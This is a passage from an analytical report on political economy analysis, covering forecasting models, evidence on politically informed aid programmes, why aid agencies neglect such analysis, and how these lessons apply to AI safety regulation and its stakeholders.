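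The result depends heavily on guesses about what actors really want. If the supportive developer praised the rule in public but privately worked for a position of 30, the weighted median under the original inputs would fall from 50 to 30. The calculation also ignores formal vetoes, so a forecast of 50 is of little use if a president who can block the law would accept no more than 30.

### Simulating the bargaining

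The weighted median describes the balance of forces before anyone negotiates. The original version of Bueno de Mesquita's model, which he developed in the 1980s, then simulates how actors put pressure on one another. It takes them in pairs and calculates whether actor A would gain by challenging actor B to adopt A's position. A's expected payoff from a challenge is

(1 − *S*) × *W* + *S* × [*P* × *W* + (1 − *P*) × *L*]

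*S* is B's salience, which also serves as the probability that B resists. *W* and *L* are the values to A of winning and losing, and *P* is A's chance of winning if B resists, given the support each side can expect from others. In the example above, the congressional leaders' salience is 0.4, so they would give way without resisting 60% of the time.

A challenges B if it expects a higher payoff from doing so than from leaving B alone. If A leaves B alone, B might keep its position or move towards the median. The program makes the same calculation from B's side. If both expect to gain from a confrontation, they come into conflict. If both believe that A has the advantage, B compromises or gives in. Each actor then chooses among the offers it has received and moves to a new position, and the process starts again.

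The 2011 version adds a score for resolve, which measures how far an actor prefers holding firm to reaching an agreement. Actors are unsure whether their rivals would rather coerce or compromise, and whether they would fight back under pressure. They first treat each possibility as equally likely, then revise their beliefs as the rounds proceed. Bargaining ends when another round would leave the actors worse off on average.

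Bueno de Mesquita applied his original model to European negotiations over emission standards for medium-sized cars, and Scholz, Calbert and Smith reproduce his inputs in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*. Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark and Luxembourg wanted the standards to apply after four years; Belgium, Greece and Ireland wanted seven; and France, Italy and the United Kingdom wanted ten. The model forecast a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the countries were willing to negotiate for longer. The actual delay was 8.83 years. A weighted average of the starting positions gives about 7.4 years, so in this case simulating the bargaining improved the forecast.

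### A record of 90% accuracy?

Much of the model's reputation comes from the CIA's use of it in the 1980s. An article from the Hoover Institution quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, as saying that the agency tested it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it accurate 90% of the time. *The New Nostradamus* reports that a study of 21 European Community decisions found it accurate 97% of the time.

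What counts as accurate is less clear. Bueno de Mesquita notes that most published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that, in Feder's evaluation, the government experts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replied in *Judging Judgment* that, in the same evaluation, both the model and the experts had the general direction right in about 90% of cases, but the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts. Feder also found that the model was right where the two disagreed.

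That is evidence of skill, but the comparison may be too easy. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored thousands of predictions by political experts, reports in *Reading tarot on K Street* that most forecasters in his competitions could not beat a simple rule that current trends will continue. He warns that when enough people make enough predictions, a few will build impressive records by chance. He finds Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive, but questions whether the model does more than average the experts' views, since averaging often improves on individual judgement. He also notes that a 90% success rate means little if the questions are easy, as when a meteorologist predicts no rain in Phoenix.

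The questions do not look trivial. Bueno de Mesquita lists several, including who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. He also tested the newer model against the assumption that nothing would change, using data from 1980 to forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. The no-change assumption did better in the 1980s, and the model did better after 1990. But he ran this test after the events, so it is weaker evidence than forecasts made in advance.

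Decisions by the European Union allow a more direct test of the averaging objection. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that an average of the governments' initial positions, weighted by influence and salience, predicted outcomes on 162 EU issues at least as well as the more complex models tested. Bueno de Mesquita later tested his new model on the same data, and on nine further issues for which experts had also estimated resolve. The table gives the errors on a 100-point scale, with every government treated as equally influential.

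| Method | Nine issues: median error | Nine issues: mean error | 162 issues: median error | 162 issues: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bargaining model | 7.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 22.8 |
| Original bargaining model | 18.5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Weighted average of starting positions | 12.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 22.5 |

The original model, the source of the 90% figure, did worse than the average on both sets. The new model was clearly the best on the nine issues, but that is a very small sample. On the 162 issues it roughly tied with the average, and a rival bargaining model by Gerald Schneider and colleagues had a lower mean error, at 19.5 points.

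Bueno de Mesquita gives two reasons for the weaker result. He had no estimates of resolve for the larger set, so he gave every government the same score. EU governments also negotiate with one another repeatedly and trade votes across issues, but he designed the model for contests in which actors can coerce one another. On 37 issues with no existing EU policy to fall back on, where he expected harder bargaining, the new model's mean error was 16.9 points, compared with 19.4 for the simple average. Side deals are common in legislatures too, so an analyst who uses the model there should compare its forecasts with the simple average.

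Outsiders have also struggled to check how the original model works. Its code had never been published, so Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, reconstructed the method from its creator's articles. Their version reproduced the general pattern of results in the car emissions case but gave "wildly different" results for an example from 1997. Changing one arbitrary setting, the probability that an unchallenged actor stays where it is, completely altered some countries' simulated relations with their rivals. The forecast also kept changing from round to round instead of settling. Their version may differ from the original, but they concluded that it would be premature for other developers to adopt the model.

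### What happens after the decision

The veto and bargaining calculations end when the actors reach a decision, so they cover adoption but not implementation. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game that continues after a government adopts a rule. Companies then choose whether to comply with the rule or evade it. If they evade it, the regulator can increase enforcement or tolerate the evasion, and a company may leave the market. Google and Meta, for example, pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

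These later moves can change the earlier judgement. A developer may drop its opposition to a strict law if it expects weak enforcement, which makes the law easier to pass but less likely to work. A government that expects enforcement to cost too much may decide not to regulate at all. An analyst therefore needs to ask whether an actor would accept a rule and why.

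## Did the analysis improve development programmes?

Supporters of political economy analysis claim that it helps staff understand local politics, that staff then design better programmes, and that those programmes achieve more. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agency may understand a country well and still lend for the wrong reform, and a well-designed programme may fail for other reasons.

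The claim that political economy analysis improves donor staff's understanding of politics is the easiest to accept, although the evidence is informal. GSDRC reports anecdotes of staff becoming more politically aware and more realistic. Few case studies trace the effects of the analysis through to programme results, partly because ordinary monitoring misses benefits such as a good relationship with a local leader.

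The evidence on whether analysis improved programme design is mixed. In Nigeria, a large political study in 2003 allowed DFID's office to try non-standard approaches. *DFID governance programming in Nigeria* (Williams, Owen and colleagues) describes how the office first concentrated on analysis and gradually paid more attention to using it. In Ghana, the World Bank had good analysis indicating that the government would struggle to control public wages in an election year. According to World Bank IEG, the Bank's loan did too little to guard against this and went ahead while the economy was unstable.

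### The World Bank's lending

IEG's 2016 study covers loans that go into a government's general budget in return for agreed reforms. These loans replaced adjustment loans. The evaluators used about 400 reviews of the reports that staff write when a loan ends, 20 longer project assessments and the documents of 40 randomly selected loans. They also interviewed Bank managers and team leaders.

In 17% of the 400 reviews, political analysis came up either as a reason for a programme's success or as something a failed programme lacked. World Bank IEG considers this a significant share, since nobody had to mention the subject. In Malawi, a loan did not achieve its intended results because its designers had not anticipated the political constraints on reforming fertiliser subsidies. The evaluators concluded that good analysis can improve a loan by identifying risks and ways to reduce them.

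But reviewers made these judgements after they knew the results, and anyone explaining a failed loan can usually find a political obstacle that a study might have revealed. IEG did not compare the success rates of loans with and without the analysis. Even that comparison could mislead, because staff have most reason to commission a study where they expect trouble, so the analysed loans might fail more often even if the analysis helped. Political judgement has also led the Bank to drop planned loans when the reforms seemed unlikely to happen. The evidence omits these successes because a loan that the Bank never makes has no completion report.

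There was also little formal analysis to evaluate. Only two of the 40 loans had a political study prepared specifically for them, although a study of the whole country was available for about half. IEG concluded that the Bank probably did too little analysis of specific reforms, partly because budgets were tight.

Its main example of missing analysis is the 2005 Dominican electricity loan. The Bank offered $150 million in three equal instalments. Staff correctly listed the main risks in advance, including fading government support and public resistance to higher tariffs, but did no further work on how to reduce them. They assumed that large, fast payments would keep the government motivated, even though earlier loans of this type had been hard to carry out. The government froze tariffs in February 2006, and the Bank waived its tariff conditions for the first two instalments. When the loan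 closed, the government still owed the sector more than $500 million in bills and subsidies.

IEG believes that a careful political study "could have made a difference", possibly by leading to a slower programme with more time to build support. That is plausible, but staff already knew about the main risks. The 2008 rise in oil prices would also have strained a better plan, since the country generated 84% of its electricity from fossil fuels.

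In Tanzania, state crop boards regulated exports such as coffee and cotton while also taking part in those markets. In 2003 the government asked for an analysis of the boards and carried it out with the Bank and the European Union. The analysts found that technical officials supported reform, but the boards and the ministry of cooperatives opposed it because they would lose control over private traders and have to answer to farmers. The study set out three options for reform.

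The Bank supported changes to the boards through two series of annual loans between 2003 and 2010. The government began funding the boards from its budget instead of a crop levy, but the cabinet did not endorse changes to their powers or accountability. In a separate 2010 analysis, the Bank warned that local officials could evade the abolition of a levy by renaming it. IEG found insignificant progress overall and only weak links between the 2003 study and the design of the loans.

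The Tanzanian case makes the Dominican one harder to interpret. If the Bank could commission a good study in Tanzania and then largely ignore it, a study might not have saved the Dominican electricity loan.

### Reviews of the case studies

Most of the published evidence consists of case studies of programmes that described themselves as politically informed. *Thinking and Working Politically* (Dasandi, Marquette and Robinson, 2016) examined some of the most influential studies and found that researchers tended to choose successes, covered few fragile states, and seldom checked whether the results lasted. The studies produced theories about what makes a programme succeed, but nobody had tested them on new cases.

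One of the best comparisons, by David Booth and Sue Unsworth, covered seven successful programmes. They found common features such as local leadership, flexible funding and long-serving staff. But they did not explain why they had picked those seven, and they had worked as consultants on at least four of them.

Studying only successes cannot show what caused them. If eight out of ten successful programmes had flexible funding, but so did eight out of ten failed ones, the funding made no visible difference. This matters in practice because aid workers told Dasandi and colleagues at several workshops that they had generally worked in a flexible, problem-driven way, even on programmes that did not achieve what they wanted.

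Three years later, Dasandi, Laws and colleagues (2019) published a larger review, *What Does the Evidence Tell Us about ‘Thinking and Working Politically’*. They collected 44 case studies by asking experts and searching Google and Google Scholar. They included only studies that explicitly examined this way of working, so they expected to find the strongest evidence for it there. They grouped the cases by political context, sector and organisation, and judged whether the methods were transparent and the conclusions well supported.

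Few studies met that standard. Almost all described a single programme, and most were by people involved in it. Only seven of the 44 programmes worked exclusively in fragile states. Very few studies discussed failures, and many did not define success. The explanations for success were so similar across countries and sectors that the reviewers could not tell whether they reflected a real pattern or "group think". Later researchers may have looked for the features that Booth and Unsworth made famous.

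In the review's example from Bangladesh, the Asia Foundation, a non-profit organisation that runs aid programmes, supported a coalition that wanted to move leather tanneries from a dangerously polluted area to a modern industrial park. By 2015, 148 of the 155 tanneries with plots in the park had begun substantial construction. That is real progress, but we cannot tell from it how many would have moved without the coalition, or whether pollution fell.

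Only one of the 44 studies, *Aiding institutional reform in developing countries* (Booth 2014), considered what would have happened without the programme. It draws lessons from the Philippines.

The reviewers were not hostile to the approach. Heather Marquette and Mark Robinson helped found the Thinking and Working Politically Community of Practice, and the 2016 review assumes that politics affects development. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to show that the approach makes aid more effective, but they did not find that it fails.

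### Reforms in the Philippines

Coalitions for Change is one of the best-known success stories. It was the main part of a partnership between the Australian government and The Asia Foundation, with a budget of A$44.1 million for 2011–2018. Its staff looked for reforms in the Philippines that were "technically sound, politically possible" and for people committed to them. They then supplied research, money, contacts and tactical advice. By the end of 2017, they had worked on 28 reforms and stopped work on seven that were making too little progress.

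The table shows some of the results in Bazeley (2018), in *Independent Completion Review of the Coalitions for Change (CfC) Program*.

| Reform | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Higher tobacco and alcohol taxes, 2012 | About A$1.3 billion a year in extra revenue, mainly for health care |
| New rules for granting title to government land, 2015 | Schools receiving title rose from about 4 a year to 2,800 in 2016 |
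| Removal of false entries from the electoral roll in Muslim Mindanao, 2012 | 600,000 ineligible voters removed |
| Better access to voting for people with disabilities | 318,013 registered for the 2016 elections, up from 82,000 in 2013 |
| Expansion of Clark airport, 2016 | 56% more passengers in early 2017 than a year before |

The Asia Foundation supplied these figures in a draft plan for the programme's next phase. Peter Bazeley, a consultant who had helped with earlier reviews and design work, had ten working days to gather information and could not collect his own data. He had no doubt that the programme had affected the scope and timing of the tobacco and alcohol taxes, but he criticised "bold assertions of causation" about wider social and economic benefits.

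The cause is clearer for some results than for others. Only about four schools a year received title to their land before the new land rules, but 2,000 did in the year the rules came in. It is hard to think of another cause for that increase, so the main uncertainty is how much the programme contributed to the rules. Changes in an airport's passenger numbers are harder to attribute because they also depend on the economy and on airlines' decisions.

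Sampling problems, or changes in how people answered, seem to have affected one survey's smoking figures. The share of people who smoked fell from 29% in 2012 to 25% in 2015, which fits other evidence that tobacco taxes reduce smoking. But the share who had never smoked rose from 50% to 59% over the same period. Former smokers cannot join that group, so it should grow only slowly, as young people reach the survey age and older smokers die.

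It is also hard to say how the tax would have fared without foreign help. Melbourne Asia Review's *How civil society in the Philippines helped pass the 'Sin Tax' law* gives a central role to Action for Economic Reforms, a Filipino campaign group. The group lobbied officials and members of Congress, and united health professionals, farmers and young people in support of the tax as a health measure. Alcohol and tobacco lobbies had blocked earlier attempts.

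The political scientist John Sidel examined the programme's role in the tax reform in 2013, and considered the possibility that it had made no difference. Bazeley relied on this work. But Sidel was himself involved in the programme. A submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, credits him with advising the programme on tactics and making "decisive interventions" in specific reforms. He later wrote a book about the programme with Jaime Faustino of The Asia Foundation, according to the foundation's *New Book on Thinking and Working Politically in the Philippines*.

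The programme's method makes its effect hard to isolate. Staff backed reforms that already had committed local supporters and withdrew from those that stalled, so they would have had a good record even if their help had achieved nothing. Bazeley also notes that the World Bank and other agencies had done the early work on some of the reforms.

However, even a small contribution could have justified the cost. The tax raised an additional A$1.3 billion a year, or about A$50 million every two weeks. If the programme brought the tax forward by two weeks, it raised more for the Philippine government than Australia spent on the entire partnership. This is not the same as a net gain to society, because smokers and drinkers paid the tax, but it shows why a donor might accept many failures for one such success.

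Better evidence came slowly. DFAT's *Philippines Coalitions for Change 2021 Independent Progress Review* (2021) recommended that the Australian government consider extending the programme to 2024, but with a more robust way of analysing its contribution. Bazeley had asked for much the same improvement in analysis three years earlier.

### Twenty years in Nigeria

The UK budgeted £276.5 million for governance programmes in Nigeria over about two decades. The programmes helped state governments plan and budget, and helped citizens' groups and the media hold those governments to account. The aim was to improve health and education by getting more out of public spending. Piron, Cummings and colleagues (2021) studied four northern states in *Twenty years of UK governance programmes in Nigeria*, using 265 documents and 68 interviews.

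For each state, they tracked a set of indicators and calculated the percentage that showed lasting improvement or good performance. In the table, "core governance" includes areas such as budgeting, the civil service and public participation. "Sector governance" covers how the state runs and funds health and education. "Services" covers final results, such as births in health facilities and primary school enrolment.

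| State | UK support since | Core governance | Sector governance | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigawa | 2001 | 83% | 85% | 88% |
| Kaduna | 2006 | 64% | 71% | 62% |
| Yobe | 2011 | 60% | 22% | 71% |
| Kano | 2005 | 36% | 31% | 100% |

Jigawa appears to confirm the theory behind the programmes, because it had the longest support and the most improvement in governance, and its services improved too. Kano does not fit the theory, since it had the least improvement in core governance but the most in services.

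Piron and colleagues attribute Kano's results to its politics. Its governors faced strong rivals and did not want reforms that would weaken their control over jobs and money. They could accept donors' health and education projects with little harm to their political position, and these projects improved services directly. Across Nigeria, the UK's health and education programmes had a combined budget of about £1.1 billion, four times that of its governance programmes. The researchers think that long-term improvement probably requires better governance, but their data cannot yet confirm this.

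They also graded the evidence that the UK had contributed to each change. An "association" means UK support and the improvement occurred together and a link is plausible. A "partial contribution" requires evidence of an actual link, and a "firm contribution" means the change would not have happened without the UK. They distinguished between these using process tracing, which looks for evidence of each step between a cause and its supposed effect. In *Getting into the Politics of why (some) Governance Programmes work* (Piron and Waldock, 2021), two people involved say they wanted to know whether the UK had influenced events or had "just been in the room".

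Piron and colleagues found that some contributions to core governance were firm and others partial. They found only an association between general governance reform and better-run health and education systems. The evidence was stronger where governance staff worked with health and education programmes on a specific obstacle, such as money not reaching clinics.

Local politics could explain many of the differences between states. Jigawa's governors had little competition and a relatively capable civil service. In Kaduna, most of the progress came after 2015, when voters elected a governor with a secure political position. He used systems that civil servants had developed earlier with UK support, but he also made drastic changes to the civil service without the programme's help. The UK may have made reform easier for willing governors, but it would have achieved much less with unwilling ones.

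The failures also fit a political explanation. Despite consistent UK support, the researchers found no lasting improvement overall in whether governments spent their budgets as planned, how they managed their staff, or how well state assemblies supervised them. Reforms in these areas threaten the jobs and contracts that governors use to reward supporters. The UK kept funding these reforms for years, even though its programmes were known for their political analysis.

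Piron and colleagues nevertheless identify the ability to think and work politically as the main reason for the programmes' successes. Their evidence cannot separate the benefits of political skill from those of money and long experience, because they had no comparison state in which the UK spent similar sums over a similar period but ignored politics. Gains in health generally exceeded the average for north-west Nigeria, but the large health programmes could explain that.

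The study was also not fully independent. A research arm of the latest UK programme carried it out, although the researchers did not work directly on the programme's activities in the states. Covid restrictions prevented them from collecting new data there, and most of the local people they interviewed had been closely associated with UK programmes.

### Evidence from large samples

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems by including failures as well as successes. Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) uses data on more than 14,000 projects by nine aid agencies. He found that giving field staff more discretion was valuable where conditions were unpredictable and results were hard to measure, as is usually the case in political reform. In a 2013 study of more than 6,000 World Bank projects, Cevdet Denizer, Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay found that success varied much more within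 countries than between them. A project manager's record on other projects also helped predict the outcome.

These results fit the idea that staff who know a country well and can act on that knowledge do better. But neither study measured political analysis. Staff with more discretion may use it to respond to politics or to fix technical problems faster. Agencies that give their staff more freedom may also differ in other ways, and a successful manager may be politically astute or just well organised. Dollar and Svensson's work on adjustment loans also did not test whether a lender does better by studying a country's politics.

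### What a fair test would need

An agency could run a more direct test by randomly assigning similar planned projects to four groups. The first would receive a political study, the second the freedom to change plans and budgets, the third both, and the fourth neither. Comparing the groups would show whether a study helps staff who cannot change their plans or budgets, and whether it adds anything for staff who can.

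The agency would have to define success before the projects began and use assessors who did not know which projects had received a study. The assessors should return several years after the funding ended to see whether the reforms had lasted, and they should also look for harm. Dasandi and colleagues note that programmes of this type often rely on well-connected insiders, which could have unintended consequences that few researchers have examined.

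The biggest obstacle to a trial is the number of projects required. In Dollar and Svensson's data, 64% of adjustment programmes succeeded. If political analysis raised this to 74%, a simple trial would need about 660 projects, half with a study and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual level of statistical significance. That is three times as many programmes as Dollar and Svensson had. If the analysis raised the success rate to 84%, about 145 projects in total would be enough. The four-way version would need more. A trial is therefore more realistic for small projects, such as support to individual districts or schools, than for loans to national governments.

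Researchers studying large reforms can make better use of comparisons. The 2016 review by Dasandi and colleagues recommends studying similar programmes in different political settings, and different programmes in the same setting. It also suggests including projects still under way. Researchers who choose a project before they know its outcome cannot select only the successes. They could also follow reforms that an agency considered but did not support. Doing so in the Philippines would have helped to show how much Coalitions for Change added there.

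Agencies do not need to wait for trial results before commissioning a study. A $200,000 study for a $150 million loan would cost about 0.13% of the loan. If a successful reform is worth at least as much as the loan, raising the chance of success by 0.13 percentage points would pay for the study. Staff time and delays would increase the real cost, but the improvement needed to justify it would probably still be far too small for any trial to detect.

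## Why do agencies often fail to act on the analysis?

Most projects went ahead without a political study, even though a study costs very little compared with the loan it informs. When staff did have studies, they often set them aside. The way aid agencies reward their employees explains much of this.

### A job for the governance team

The most detailed evidence comes from *Can aid bureaucracies think politically?* (Yanguas and Hulme, 2014), which studied DFID and the World Bank. It draws on hundreds of internal documents and interviews with more than 60 specialists and aid workers at headquarters and in Bangladesh, Ghana and Uganda. Both agencies were known as leaders in political economy analysis, so the practice should have had a better chance of taking hold there than elsewhere.

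Political economy analysis had changed little at DFID or the World Bank by 2013. Neither agency required a political study before planning its work in a country. DFID had made governance assessments compulsory in 2007 but later dropped the rule. Formal studies seldom covered even a tenth of a DFID office's active projects, and the share at the Bank was lower.

DFID's procedures could also discourage staff from being frank about politics. The "business case" for each project had compulsory sections on subjects such as climate change, but none on politics. A central unit had to review only projects that cost more than £40 million or were politically sensitive, novel or contentious. A project leader who described the political risks in full could therefore trigger a review and delay approval.

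The World Bank did not firmly require political economy studies, so individual managers decided whether to do them. From 2009 to 2012, the Bank's managers in Ghana commissioned a national study and several shorter ones on particular sectors. Their successors had other priorities and did not carry out a new national study due in 2012. In Uganda, managers wanted a study for every sector. Staff used the results to design transport and agriculture projects, but Yanguas and Hulme found no evidence that the Bank had dropped a project because of them.

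Lack of training was not the main problem, at least at DFID. About 300 of its advisers had taken a course in the analysis, and three-quarters of them were not governance specialists. But advisers in Uganda saw the analysis as the governance adviser's job. In Bangladesh, the Bank's project teams were reluctant to involve governance colleagues, who might interrupt the flow of money. A 2012 Bank strategy claimed that most staff considered some attention to political economy essential, but it relied on a survey of only public sector specialists.

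These findings cover three countries in the early 2010s, before the Bank reorganised, and rely heavily on anonymous interviews. They are better evidence of why staff neglected the analysis then than of how often staff neglect it now.

### The pressure to spend

Aid agencies reward staff largely for spending their project budgets. Hout (2015), in *Putting political economy to use in aid policies*, describes this as "moving money", a phrase borrowed from the economist William Easterly. A study that recommends waiting, or having no project at all, makes the budget harder to spend. Hudson and Marquette (2015), in *Mind the gaps*, likewise report that a record of spending can determine whether a career succeeds or fails, often regardless of what the money achieved.

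Timing makes this worse. A delay hurts the project leader immediately, while a failed reform may become obvious only years later. Since few staff stay in one place for more than two or three years, the person who ignored the warning has usually left by then.

Foreign policy can also override the analysis. In 2012 several European governments froze aid to Rwanda over its alleged involvement in the civil war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Hout considers the evidence very strong. Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands kept their freezes in place, but after barely a month the British development secretary decided that Rwanda had engaged constructively with the peace process and that £16 million in budget support could resume. A better study of Rwandan politics would probably not have changed that decision.

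Hout also argues that agencies avoid the most uncomfortable implication of their own analysis, which is that a donor has to take sides if it wants a reform that takes privileges away from a powerful group. The donor may even have to work with opportunists, who will abandon the cause when it stops being useful to them. This is awkward for any foreign government, and the World Bank's founding articles forbid the Bank to interfere in its members' political affairs.

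In a 2016 study of budget loans, the Bank's own evaluators blamed the shortage of analysis on tight budgets, reliance on governments' national plans, and the lack of a confidential place to discuss sensitive findings. Bank staff had already widely seen the analysis as "optional and only undertaken with additional resources", according to a 2012 Bank document quoted by Yanguas and Hulme. Those resources often came from a fund financed by Britain, the Netherlands and Norway, which paid for 39 political studies between 2008 and 2012.

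A national plan can make a study seem unnecessary because the government appears to have committed itself already, as in the Dominican electricity case. The Bank's office in Bangladesh circulated very little of its governance analysis because it feared damaging relations with the government.

### Were the studies useful?

Staff sometimes had good reason to ignore a study. DFID admitted in 2005 that most of its Drivers of Change reports concentrated on "what is already known", and that few suggested anything practical. Peter Evans, who has commissioned political research since the early 2000s and strongly supports it, accepts in *Political research is good for you (in the end)* (2026) that researchers are often better at finding problems than at offering workable alternatives.

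A useful study can arrive too late. The first one Evans commissioned examined a plan to reduce arsenic in water supplies. The technical case was strong, and staff had already drafted the business case. The researchers concluded that the plan was unrealistic because it relied on powerful, high-spending parts of the government submitting to a small new unit. Some of Evans's colleagues had privately had similar doubts, but the finding undermined months of work and annoyed people. *The evolving art of political economy analysis* (Copestake and Williams, 2012) warns that the analysis can become a ritual when an agency has already fixed a programme's goals and timetable.

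But poor or late studies only partly explain why agencies fail to act. Few projects had a formal study even four years after DFID and the Bank issued their more practical guides in 2009. The Bank also made little use of the Tanzanian crop board study, although it was early and practical.

### Should the analysis be compulsory?

Yanguas and Hulme conclude that the pressures against the analysis are so strong that agencies will not absorb it unless they are required to. They note that social impact assessments did become part of standard procedure. But many supporters of political analysis resist a standard format, partly because they fear it would replace the informal thinking they want to encourage. Hudson and Marquette warn that staff already treat much of the analysis as a box to tick. DFID's experience partly supports this view, since even when a governance assessment was available, advisers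 in other fields tended to assume that it applied only to governance work.

The alternative is light, continuous analysis. At one World Bank event, staff from several agencies admitted that their most useful political information came from conversations with taxi drivers, journalists and opposition politicians. These conversations cost little and provide current information. But staff rarely write them down, so colleagues cannot check the information, and the agency loses it when the person moves to another country.

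As a compromise, DFID's office in Bangladesh had advisers from every field meet for an hour to discuss each business case as it developed. Yanguas and Hulme report that sector advisers began to look at governance issues more carefully before these meetings. Advisers can't easily satisfy a requirement like this with a consultant's report that nobody has read, because colleagues can ask questions. Still, this was one office, and nobody measured whether its projects improved.

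Staff also need the freedom to act on what they learn. USAID found that staff had more scope to work politically in programmes that did not tie them to particular institutions. Fixed targets can remove that freedom. Christopher Grady, a senior adviser at USAID from 2020 to 2025, proposes separating the system that holds contractors to account from the systems for managing programmes and setting overall strategy. Contractors would then have a reason to pursue the programme's goal instead of delivering a specified list of outputs.

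Copestake and Williams recommend that agencies also analyse themselves, including the pressure on their staff to spend and the biases of their analysts. This is still unusual. According to Devpolicy's *The four political economy fields of development programming* (2025), current practice concentrates on the politics outside the programme. By analysing themselves, agencies can also learn which reforms are unrealistic. Hudson and Marquette think government aid agencies will almost certainly never escape the pressure to spend, because that would mean exempting them from normal civil service rules and making them less accountable to parliament. They suggest smaller changes, such as giving a respected senior employee the job of bringing teams together. When one agency tried to design a joint health and governance programme, scheduling a meeting between the two teams could take weeks.

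### Reform inside USAID, and its end

David Jacobstein, a democracy specialist, worked at USAID for 15 years and belonged to a group that tried to spread political analysis through the agency. He published his account of the effort in September 2025 and announced it in *A reflection on TWP at USAID*. In *FYI*, a letter to colleagues later that month, Jacobstein (2025) describes the group's approach as working with the power and interests that already existed inside the agency.

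USAID Learning Lab's *Advancing Work with the Grain at USAID* describes how supporters of political analysis wrote short practical tips, planned joint work with teams in countries such as Morocco, and linked their ideas to the "journey to self-reliance", the agency's policy at the time of preparing countries to manage without aid. That link let them present political analysis as a way to achieve something the agency's leaders already wanted.

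Jacobstein believes that the approach has advanced as a set of tactics, but that larger questions of strategy remain open. *What Localization Taught Me About Democracy*, a later essay (Jacobstein, 2026), suggests why. Congress set many of USAID's objectives by reserving money for particular purposes, and embassies set others in their country strategies. Local staff and organisations could influence how a project worked, but had much less say over its purpose.

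In Bosnia, for example, local organisations carried out most of USAID's programmes, but every project had to show how it brought the country closer to joining the EU. In the mid-2010s, mothers in the city of Tuzla protested when someone connected to the city administration tried to take over parkland for a restaurant. Two organisations funded by USAID came and told the women how to protest. The women objected that these groups did not speak for them, but the women were still left out of the negotiations. Pressing for legal reforms was what the organisations knew how to do, because USAID had paid them to do it.

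Jacobstein saw better results where USAID had not chosen the outcome in advance. For example, communities in Colombia chose to work on electricity access, and communities in Kyrgyzstan chose fair grading in schools. These are one insider's recollections, but they match what happened at the World Bank in Uganda, where analysis changed how projects were designed but did not stop any.

In *Systems thinking and institutional performance*, Brinkerhoff and Jacobstein (2015) expected some of USAID's related reforms to last, within the limits of a federal agency. USAID closed in July 2025, according to Georgetown University's *The Future of Development Work*. A speaker in CFR's *Year Without USAID and What Comes Next* said that 60 missions had closed and that half the staff were not American.

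The loss of local staff probably did the most damage to political analysis. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) explains that Americans typically moved on after two or three years, while local employees maintained the relationships. It also reports that when the United States expanded its work in Pakistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials found that earlier dismissals of local staff had badly weakened their contacts and understanding of local politics. Former USAID staff and their partners have since recovered more than 270,000 files and recorded 100 interviews with departed colleagues (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026), but this archive of past findings cannot replace employees whom local officials trust.

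The practice continues elsewhere. In 2025, the UK Foreign Office issued guidance on a quick form of the analysis (Mujuru, 2025, *TWP CoP September-October 2025 Newsletter*). Evans helped found Open PEA, a University of Oxford programme that publishes its studies for anyone to use. He wanted philanthropists to fund it instead of governments.

Two months after USAID closed, Duncan Green of the London School of Economics assessed the field's prospects in *The past, present and future of Political Economy Analysis in aid and development*. By Jacobstein's account, Green recommends "judo moves", which use an agency's existing interests instead of fighting them, and cites the view that crises are the real test of political understanding. Green also connects the analysis to value for money. This would make concern for results an argument for political studies, whereas DFID staff had earlier told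 Yanguas and Hulme that the demand for measurable results made such studies harder to justify.

Evans applies the argument to the problem of invented jobs in garment training in Bangladesh. Researchers estimated in 2022 that this fraud might be wasting 10% to 30% of an investment of more than $1 billion. Their study cost only £130,000, but the money came from Evans's small research budget, not from the international lenders who stood to benefit. Jacobstein worries that agencies will define value as whatever outputs they can easily test.

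### Paying for an unwelcome answer

Any organisation that commissions a feasibility study, including one that works on AI policy, can face similar pressures. An AI policy group may have a campaign under way, a funder who favours a particular law, or staff who have spent years promoting one. Suppose its main funder wants a law requiring developers to get government approval before they release advanced models. A consultant who hopes for more work has a reason to exaggerate the chance that the law will pass. If an AI developer is paying for the study, the consultant may be tempted to conclude that the same law cannot pass.

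Hudson and Marquette note that development consultants have an incentive to "massage" gloomy findings into something more appealing. Copestake and Williams see an obvious risk of bias when the people who conduct a study benefit if the programme continues, and warn that joint studies can lead to self-censorship.

The best protection is to commission the study before choosing the policy, and to write down in advance which findings would change the plan. For example, a group might decide to switch from an approval law to independent audits if the analyst finds no way to get the law through a particular committee. It also needs to keep enough money and staff time free to make the switch. The analyst's fee and future work should not depend on the findings. Evans insists that every team include someone with experience in political research, because experts in the subject often share the assumptions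 behind the plan. In AI policy, a team of engineers and safety researchers should therefore not judge feasibility alone.

It is harder to decide whether to publish an analysis. Evans regrets that most of the early studies stayed private, because nobody could challenge them and other agencies kept making the same mistakes. But a campaign group that publishes which legislators it thinks it can win over may lose those legislators. It could publish its method and its estimate of the law's chances of passing, withhold the names, and later report whether the estimate was right.

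## Who gains and who loses from AI safety rules, and how do they use their influence?

AI safety rules would place most of their direct costs on frontier developers, but not all of these companies oppose them. In the 2026 US midterm elections, OpenAI's president and some of its investors financed a campaign network that wanted light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit linked to a network that wanted stronger safeguards. Many other groups also have a stake, and their positions vary by measure.

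### The actors

| Actor | Stake | Main resources | Measures it backs or fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Testing costs, delays, liability, public trust | Money and technical knowledge | Divided over how strict the rules should be |
| AI investors | The value of many companies, including young ones | Very large donations | Leading investors fight state laws and back one light national standard |
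| Chip makers | Sales at home and abroad | Money, and products the whole industry needs | Likely to fight export controls and limits on development |
| Open-weight developers | Freedom to release models that anyone can download | Programmers and firms that rely on their models | Likely to fight approval before release, and liability for misuse |
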